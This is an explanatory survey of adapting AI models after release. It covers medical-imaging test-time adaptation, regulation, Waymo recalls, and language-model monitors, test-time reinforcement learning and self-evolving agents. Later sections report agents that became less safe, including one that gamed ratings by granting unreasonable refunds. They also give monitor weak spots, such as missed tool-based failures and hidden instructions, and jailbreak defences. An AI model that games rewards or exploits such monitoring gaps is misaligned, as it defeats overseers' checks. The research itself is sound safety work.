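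The monitor also adds computation, since the adapted model has to process the calibration images after every update. Using 100 images instead of 1,000 made little difference, apart from a slight delay when the shift was gradual. A bigger drawback is that the monitor can react slowly because, like the original method, it averages errors since release. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that the delays may be too long where a late alarm does much more harm than a false one.

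### Updating only on evidence of a shift

Tent changes the network even when the new films are just like the old ones. *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (Bar, Shaer and Romano, 2024) proposes a method, POEM, that makes the size of each update depend on evidence that something has changed. Like WATCH, it uses a gambler, but this one bets on the entropy of the network's predictions.

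Before release, POEM records the source model's entropy on a set of ordinary films. For each new film, it finds the rank u, the share of those recorded entropies that are no higher than the new one. If nothing has changed, the ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The gambler's money is multiplied by

1 + ε(u − 0.5)

where ε is the size of the bet. It starts at zero and moves up or down according to which bets would have paid off. POEM then computes a target rank

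ũ = ½εu² + u(1 − ε/2)

and looks up the entropy at that rank among the ordinary films. Finally, it adjusts the network's normalisation layers to move the film's entropy towards this target.

Suppose a film from the new scanner has a higher entropy than 80% of ordinary films. At the start, ε is 0, so the target rank is also 0.8 and the update leaves the network unchanged. If high entropies keep appearing and ε rises to 1, the target rank for such a film falls to 0.72, and the update makes the network slightly more confident. If the ranks followed exactly the pattern that the gambler bets on, the formula would make the target ranks evenly spread again.

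The target can also be higher than the current entropy. If the network has become too confident, low ranks dominate and ε becomes negative. With ε = −1, a film at rank 0.2 gets a target of 0.28, so the update makes the network less confident. Tent lacks this correction because its loss always falls as confidence rises.

However, Schirmer and colleagues point out that a change in entropy may or may not make a model perform worse. More doubtful films could arrive in January because more patients have pneumonia, and POEM might then make the network more confident even though the scanner has not changed. A network could also misread many films while its entropies look normal. POEM limits unnecessary updates, but the hospital would still need a separate check on errors, such as the risk monitor.

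### Frozen copies, limits and rollback

If a hospital keeps a frozen copy of the source model running beside the adapted one, radiologists can read fewer films to check whether adaptation helps. When the two models give a film the same diagnosis, both are right or both are wrong, so any difference in their error rates comes from the films on which they disagree. Suppose they disagree on 80 of 1,000 films, and radiologists read only those 80. The adapted model is right on 45, the frozen one on 30, and neither on five. The adapted model therefore makes 15 fewer errors, which lowers the error rate by 1.5 percentage points. If the models were equally accurate, chance would still produce a split at least this uneven about 10% of the time, so the hospital might want to check more films before trusting the result.

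This comparison takes much less work than reading all 1,000 films, but it cannot measure the error rate, because both models may be wrong about many of the other 920. Counting disagreements without reading the films is also of limited use, because a sudden rise could mean either that the adapted model has collapsed or that it is getting films from the new scanner right when the frozen model cannot.

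Developers can also limit how much adaptation changes the model's parameters, although this does not by itself limit the error rate. In the earlier example of Tent's confident errors, an offset of 2 changed two correct pneumonia diagnoses to healthy. Those films had a logit difference of −1, so capping the offset at 0.5 would have kept both diagnoses correct. The same cap would also have stopped adaptation from correcting any diagnosis that was wrong by more than 0.5. In a deep network, the effect of a cap is much harder to predict because a small change in an early layer can grow as it passes through later ones.

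Rollback means restoring an earlier version of the model when the current one fails a check. The hospital has to store all the values that adaptation can change, including the normalisation statistics, and record which version read each film. If the network reads 200 films a day and the alarm comes five days after the failure, rollback repairs the network, but 1,000 diagnoses may still need review.

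Rollback can also be the wrong response. The risk monitor may raise an alarm because adaptation has damaged the network, or because the new films are so difficult that even a well-adapted network does badly. In the experiment with gradually increasing noise, the source model made more errors than the version adapted with Tent, so restoring it would have increased the error rate. Comparing the two models on a few labelled films first would help the hospital choose between rolling back and taking the network offline.

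The most cautious option is to let a separate copy of the network adapt and to release the updated copy only after it passes a test on labelled films. This is close to ordinary retraining, with similar delays. The test should include films from the old scanner, in case adapting has made the network worse at reading them. It should also compare each update with a fixed reference as well as with its predecessor. If the only rule were that no monthly update may be more than one percentage point worse than the last, twelve updates that each lose half a point would all pass, and the network would end the year six points worse. With 1,000 test films, a loss of half a point is also too small to distinguish from chance.

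### Approving changes in advance

A regulator that required a new application for every update would make frequent updates impractical. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses this with the predetermined change control plan, which a manufacturer submits for review together with its device. The current version of the recommendations is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan has three parts, as Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, reports. The manufacturer of the X-ray network might fill them in like this:

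- *Planned changes:* adjust the network to new scanner models, without adding any diagnoses.
- *Method for developing, validating and implementing the changes:* collect 500 labelled films from each new scanner, and release the update only if the network misreads no more than 12% of them.
- *Assessment of their impact:* describe the expected benefits and the risks, such as lower accuracy on old scanners, and how the manufacturer will control those risks.

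Manufacturers can then make the covered changes without a new marketing application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Adding tuberculosis to the list of diagnoses would fall outside this plan and could require a new application.

The guidance does not rule out automatic changes. It recommends that a plan state whether software or people will carry out the changes, and whether updates will be the same for all devices or differ by site. But methods such as Tent fit the scheme poorly, because a plan needs a way to validate each change, and Tent changes the model with every batch, without labels to validate the result. A manufacturer might have more success with a narrow mechanism, such as renormalisation within stated limits, if it tested the mechanism on many scanners before release. The regulator would then approve a rule for changing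 the model instead of each resulting model.

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to systems it classes as high-risk, which include many medical devices and tools for screening job applicants. The provider, usually the developer, must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. A later "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment.

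The Act also requires providers of these systems to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, if the X-ray network tends to miss pneumonia in older patients, and the hospital stores its diagnoses as labels for the next round of training, the next version will learn the same mistake. Test-time adaptation carries a similar risk over a much shorter period.

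It is often unclear which changes are substantial. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a retailer that retrains its recruitment system on the latest 12 months of applications. The data are of the same kind as before, but the system's performance may shift slightly across demographic groups. Whether this is a substantial modification depends heavily on which changes were foreseen in the first assessment, so providers have a reason to define those changes broadly. A customer can also take on the provider's duties. For example, a hospital that substantially modified its X-ray network could become the provider of the modified system. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on these questions.

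An approved change to one model can shift the distribution of another model's inputs. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital where one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and a second uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm about the patient after surgery. The first system's provider recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, and the recalibration makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The second system now receives risk scores distributed differently from those it was tested on, and may perform worse although nobody has changed it. Assessing each system's updates separately would miss this problem.

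These EU requirements do not yet apply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments now in force have moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for one large group of high-risk systems, mainly stand-alone ones such as recruitment tools. For high-risk AI built into products, the start date is 2 August 2028, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. The amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), cites delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national bodies and procedures for assessment.

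The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's first guidance on certifying machine learning for aircraft, issued in 2021, covered only offline learning, in which developers finish training before approval and the model stays fixed in operation. New flight data can still improve such a model, but the developers have to train and check a new version on the ground.

### Updates to a whole fleet

Developers can also update every copy of a system at once, as Waymo does with its driverless taxis. Testing and human review do not guarantee that such an update will solve the problem it is meant to fix. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes how its cars drove into freeway construction zones. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs. On 18 May, seven cars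 near San Francisco drove between cones into closed lanes. Some of the cars had failed to recognise the construction zone or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

Waymo restricted freeway driving after incidents in closed lanes, and its safety board reviewed the problem in June. Between 16 and 29 June, the company installed new software on all 3,871 affected cars, and it began returning to freeways on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars were involved in 11 more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. California then barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. Its November recall for closed lanes covers 4,488 vehicles and had no final fix by the end of the month. The incidents caused no reported collisions or injuries. The June update did not eliminate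 the problem, and we cannot tell whether it made incidents less frequent without knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove before and after June.

The second November recall concerned intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo completed the update on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

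In November 2026, NHTSA also began examining whether an earlier update to Waymo's software had failed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some Waymo cars that had stopped for a school bus drove on while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo updated the software in late 2025, but most of the reported violations happened after the update.

Investigators can ask that question because the update has a known date and the company knows which software each car was running. If thousands of cars had each adapted on their own, investigators would have to reconstruct each car's state at the time of its incident. But a mistake in a shared update can affect every car at once. Shared updates can also be slow. Six weeks passed between the May incidents and the end of the June update, and in the meantime Waymo relied on keeping its cars off freeways. A car that adapted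 by itself could change within seconds, but a method such as Tent would not help here, because making predictions more confident does not show the car that driving between the cones was a mistake.

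## Language models and agents after release

It is hard to say what is OOD for a large language model, which generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Such a model has learned from much of the written record and can attempt almost any request, whereas a chest X-ray network has three possible answers and a training set that its developers can inspect. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids the problem by training a small model from scratch on simple stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, so a story with typos is sure to be unfamiliar. A hospital that buys a commercial language model has no such control over the training data.

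### What "unfamiliar" can mean

Suppose the hospital uses a language model to summarise patients' notes, and a nurse asks it for a drug dose. The training data probably contain many texts about doses, but the hospital tested only summaries. It is therefore more useful for the hospital to detect requests outside the tested use than requests outside the training data. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) takes this approach, using a small second model to recognise requests outside a permitted subject from how the language model's internal activations change between layers.

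A model that handles one kind of unfamiliar request well may not handle another well. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested language models on several unfamiliar datasets throughout fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task). After removing the effect of performance on familiar data, they found that whether scores on two of these datasets rose and fell together depended on the model, with no general pattern.

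A request can also be within the tested use but have no answer. If the notes do not mention allergies, the model should say so instead of guessing. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested 20 leading models on 20 datasets that included questions with unknown answers, false premises and missing details. Larger models were little better at declining to answer, and fine-tuning for reasoning made models decline 24% less often on average. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem can be solved, but often answer unsolvable problems anyway. A monitor that reads a model's activations might therefore detect that a problem is unsolvable even when the model answers it.

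### Alarms for unfamiliar conversations

Many developers run a guard model, a classifier that reads conversations and flags unsafe ones. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether guard models recognise kinds of failure they were not trained on. Commercial guard models have already been trained on most known failures, so the researchers trained their own and left out seven kinds, including extreme flattery, insecure code and false claims that a failed software action had worked. "Out-of-distribution" here means absent from the guard models' safety training, since similar text may well have appeared in their pretraining data.

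The researchers then added two OOD scores. One is the Mahalanobis distance between a conversation's activations and those of safe training conversations. The other is perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model trained on safe conversations. If that model gives the n tokens probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

Perplexity averages over all the tokens in a text, so a few very unlikely tokens can raise it less than many moderately unlikely ones. If every token in a 200-token reply has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. It rises to 3.2 if 60 flattering tokens have a probability of 0.1 instead, but only to 2.3 if five strange tokens have a probability of 0.001 each. Feng and colleagues saw this pattern in their tests, where perplexity helped to detect flattery but not false reports about software actions. *AP-OOD* (2026)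 describes a similar weakness in detectors that average a text's features, and proposes a method that keeps more information about individual tokens.

The final score was the guard model's score plus a weighted out-of-distribution (OOD) score. The table gives results for a nine-billion-parameter model, at a threshold that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. The last column shows false alarms on safe conversations that the researchers translated into Swahili.

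| Monitor | Unfamiliar failures caught | False alarms, Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With both | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| With Mahalanobis distance and 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection helped more than a much larger guard model. In another family of models, the best 1.5-billion-parameter combination of a guard model and an OOD detector matched or beat a 32-billion-parameter guard model alone. But the Mahalanobis detector flagged nearly every harmless conversation in a new language. Twenty examples in that language removed most of these false alarms, although developers would first have to notice the problem, and other kinds of harmless new input might need their own examples. No method caught even 20% of the insecure code or the deceptive uses of software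 tools.

In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) use out-of-distribution (OOD) detection as the only safeguard. Their detector learns from about 40,000 safe prompts and flags prompts that are unusual relative to them. When set to catch 95% of the harmful examples in a collection of offensive language, it flagged 2.0% of safe prompts, while the best existing method they tested flagged 75.2%.

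The safe prompts used to test the detector came from the same collections as its training prompts, while the harmful ones came from elsewhere, so the detector could have relied partly on differences in source or style, as image detectors did before ImageNet-OOD. The same doubt applies to its good results in more than 14 languages. If the safe prompts were in English, a detector that flagged everything in other languages would also do well. This objection applies less to the 75% reduction in refusals of harmless requests that Ganguly and colleagues report on a separate benchmark.

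A detector that performs well in a small test can fail on more varied inputs. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a monitor that checked for unusual responses from a model that might be following instructions hidden in its input. The monitor's AUROC was 82% at first, but with realistically varied inputs it flagged 92% of normal responses. Comparing each response only with normal responses to the same test prompt cut this false positive rate to 30%. The monitor detected only 60% of cases in which the model followed a hidden instruction without leaving a trace in its response.

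### Alarms from internal activations

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested whether activations reveal a change in how a model reaches its answers. They fine-tuned two models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name from another. They trained detectors on easy questions with names from the first group, then had them flag prompts with names from the second group among harder questions with new names. A developer would face a similar task if people could check a model's answers to easy questions but not to hard ones.

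The best detector averaged an AUROC of 93.6% on Mistral 7B and 79.1% on Llama 3.1 8B, the two models tested. It could compare the test questions with one another before scoring them, which a detector cannot do if it must raise an alarm at the first unusual question. Detectors without this advantage did somewhat worse. On Llama, their average scores on tasks other than arithmetic were all below 80%, and many were close to chance. Detection was usually harder with many names than with the two in the original test, so earlier detectors had probably learned to recognise a name instead of a faulty rule. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful for low-stakes uses, but that high-stakes uses need better detectors and tests.

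*Watch the Weights* (2025) uses the changes that fine-tuning made to a model's weights to decide which activations to monitor. The monitor records their normal range during ordinary conversations and flags anything outside it. In a test on several models from which developers had tried to remove certain knowledge, the monitor flagged between 36% and 95% of uses of that knowledge, depending on the model, with false alarms on at most 1.8% of ordinary conversations. That rate is low partly because the same conversations set the normal range, but for one model it was also only 0.9% on a separate set of exam questions.

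### Four ways to adapt a released model

A hospital that wants summaries in its own style has several ways to get them:

| Method | What changes | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Put three good summaries in the prompt | The text the model reads | One conversation |
| Let the system store notes on past corrections | A memory outside the model | Until someone deletes the notes |
| Train the model on incoming requests | The model's weights | Until someone restores the old weights |
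| Ask the developer for a new version | The weights, for every user of that version | Until the next version |

Stored memory and weight updates during use carry more risk than examples in the prompt or new model versions, because one request can affect later ones without anyone approving the change. Examples in the prompt last only for the conversation, and a developer can test a new version before release.

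Niu and colleagues distinguish such lasting changes from test-time scaling, which uses more computation to produce an answer. For example, a model can answer a question many times and return its most common answer. This normally leaves the model unchanged, but some methods combine the two by training the model on the extra answers.

### Learning from a majority vote

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a language model on problems without giving it the answers. For each problem, it does the following:

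1. Sample 64 solutions from the model.
2. Treat the most common final answer as the correct one.
3. Choose 32 of the solutions. Give each a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the most common one, and 0 otherwise.
4. Adjust the weights to make solutions with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

The researchers went through each set of problems 10 to 80 times. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a broader set. Its accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. On MATH-500, training with majority votes worked almost as well as training with the correct answers.

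These scores come from the same problems the model had trained on, although it never saw the answers. Accuracy also rose on sets of problems it had not trained on, so it did not just memorise its own majority answers. But part of the improvement may have come from shorter solutions. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, the average length of a smaller model's solutions fell from 2,339 tokens to 624. The limit was 3,072 tokens, so the original model may often have run out of space before giving an answer.

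Training on majority answers can work even when many of them are wrong. Suppose the correct answer is 15. Of 64 solutions, ten give 12, three give 15, and the other 51 give various wrong answers. The method treats 12 as correct because it is the most common answer, but it still rightly gives the other 51 no reward, so 80% of its reward decisions are right. On AIME 2024, only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the reward decisions were. A high percentage can still mislead. In the example, all ten rewarded solutions were wrong, so the update makes the model more likely to answer 12.

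### When the majority is wrong

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, analysed how far more sampling can help. Suppose a problem has two possible answers, and each sampled solution is correct with probability ρ. If ρ is above ½, then for an odd number m of solutions

P(majority wrong) ≤ exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

If ρ is below ½, the same expression is an upper limit on the probability that the majority is right. With ρ = 0.6, the majority is wrong at most 27% of the time with 65 solutions and at most 0.6% with 257. With ρ = 0.4, the majority of 257 solutions is wrong at least 99.4% of the time. More samples make the vote steadier but cannot correct a mistake that the model usually makes, and the votes alone cannot show whether ρ is above or below ½.

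*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual problems during training. Across three models and two sets of problems, the models learned to solve only 0.7% of problems that they had previously failed, as a share of all problems, and got worse at 21.6%. The models could already solve another 44.5%, and on these, training mainly made the correct answers more consistent.

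The damage varied greatly between models. On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B got worse at 53.8% of problems, but Qwen3-4B, which could already solve most of them, got worse at only 0.8%. Llama's average accuracy still rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, so many of its losses must have been small or outweighed by larger gains on other problems.

Lin and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no labels, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one training step to the next. This share first rises, then collapses as the model settles on one answer to each problem, and accuracy falls only afterwards. Their method reduces or skips risky updates and gives small rewards to common minority answers. It cut the share of problems on which Llama got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%, and raised its average accuracy over four sets of problems from 24.1% with ordinary TTRL to 29.2%.

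Newer methods also try to limit the harm from unreliable votes. A method by Wang, Wang and colleagues updates the model more cautiously when its sampled answers disagree, and it matched or beat the strongest earlier method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test. It cannot help when a model is consistently wrong. *MS-TTRL* (2026) notes that most methods still judge answers by how often they occur. Frequency is a poor guide when a question has several correct answers, because the most common one can crowd out the rest.

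Another approach lets a model write its own training material. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) describe SEAL, in which a model turns a new input into examples for fine-tuning and can also choose settings for the training. To do this well, the model must first be trained with reinforcement learning, where the reward is the updated model's performance on a task. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that such a system changes itself only within narrow limits, because people decide in advance how its material is turned into new weights.

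### Whether safety behaviour survives

Training on one task can change how a model responds to other tasks. Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often five small models complied with harmful requests before and after test-time reinforcement learning on competition mathematics. The rate changed by no more than six percentage points in 14 of 15 comparisons and fell from 35% to 5% in the other.

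Adding harmful requests to the stream changed the results, because the majority vote rewarded whatever the model already tended to do. One model's compliance with one collection of requests fell from 36% to 2%, but its compliance with another rose from 82% to 94%. In every case, the models also improved less in mathematics than they did without the harmful requests. Adding harmless instructions instead made all three models in that test more likely to comply with harmful requests. An operator who tests adaptation only on mathematics could therefore miss how the model changes with a normal mix of users.

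Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents, which are systems that use a language model to carry out tasks with software tools. In one experiment, a coding agent completed three rounds of ordinary programming tasks and saved notes on the strategies that had worked. With these notes in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of harmful coding requests, down from 99.4%. It carried out 20.6% of the harmful requests, up from 0.6%, and in many other cases it neither refused nor succeeded. Telling the agent to treat the notes as references rather than rules raised refusals to 66.9%.

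The model's weights had not changed, so deleting the notes should restore its earlier behaviour. Damage from training is harder to undo. Shao and colleagues also tested models trained on tasks they had generated themselves, and all of them became less safe. Extra safety training raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to only 62.8%.

An agent's behavior can also change suddenly. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of work by a customer-service agent with a memory, testing it every ten rounds. It behaved stably until round 60, when its rate of unsafe actions jumped, so a check at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. Shortly before the jump, the agent had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it then began treating refunds as a way to earn good ratings. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), household agents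 also became less safe early on, although their memories came only from harmless tasks, and none returned to its original level of safety.

Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) argue in *SEABench* that comparing an agent before and after it adapts does not show which failures the adaptation caused, because an agent can behave differently each time it runs. They therefore paired each adapting agent with one that could not change. The adapting agents could rewrite their instructions, memory or tools while handling a fictional person's emails, calendar and finances. One agent wrote a tool that removed private details only on request, rather than by default.

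The adapting agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while their non-adapting partners failed none. This contrast exaggerates the effect of adaptation, because the researchers had searched for tasks that only the adapting agent would fail. Across all the tasks generated in the search, adapting agents failed in 32% of 3,435 attempts and their partners in 24%. This difference of eight percentage points is a fairer estimate, although these tasks also came from a search for failures. Adaptation also raised the share of tasks completed in the 720 tests from 35.7% to 47.2%.

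Das and colleagues also built a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning. For one model, it stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe cases (9.7%). It stopped about 90% of the failures from altered instructions or memory, but only 55% of those from tools. An agent's reasoning can look harmless when the fault is in a tool it uses, so a reviewer would have to inspect the tools and outputs too.

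### Updating safeguards from a few examples

Developers can also use detection to decide when and how to adapt a safeguard. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied this approach for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. They assumed that developers would identify some jailbreaks after they succeeded. A language model then generated about 1,000 similar prompts for each jailbreak strategy, and the developers used these and harmless requests to retrain a classifier that screens incoming prompts. The main model stays the same, so developers can test the new classifier separately before releasing it.

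The researchers tried six attack strategies and gave the defence one example of each. Retraining the classifier cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by 99.6% and that of unseen variants by 93.6%, with only a small increase in refusals of ordinary requests. A simpler defence, filtering prompts for telltale text patterns, also worked well against the original attacks but much less well against the variants. All the variants belonged to strategies included in the examples, so the results do not measure performance against an entirely new strategy.

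The benefit also depends on how quickly developers find the first example. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a case where a method gets past all of a model's safeguards. A response that takes a month comes too late if the method lets someone cause large-scale harm within days, but the developer may still have time to act if a novice would need months of work to cause it.
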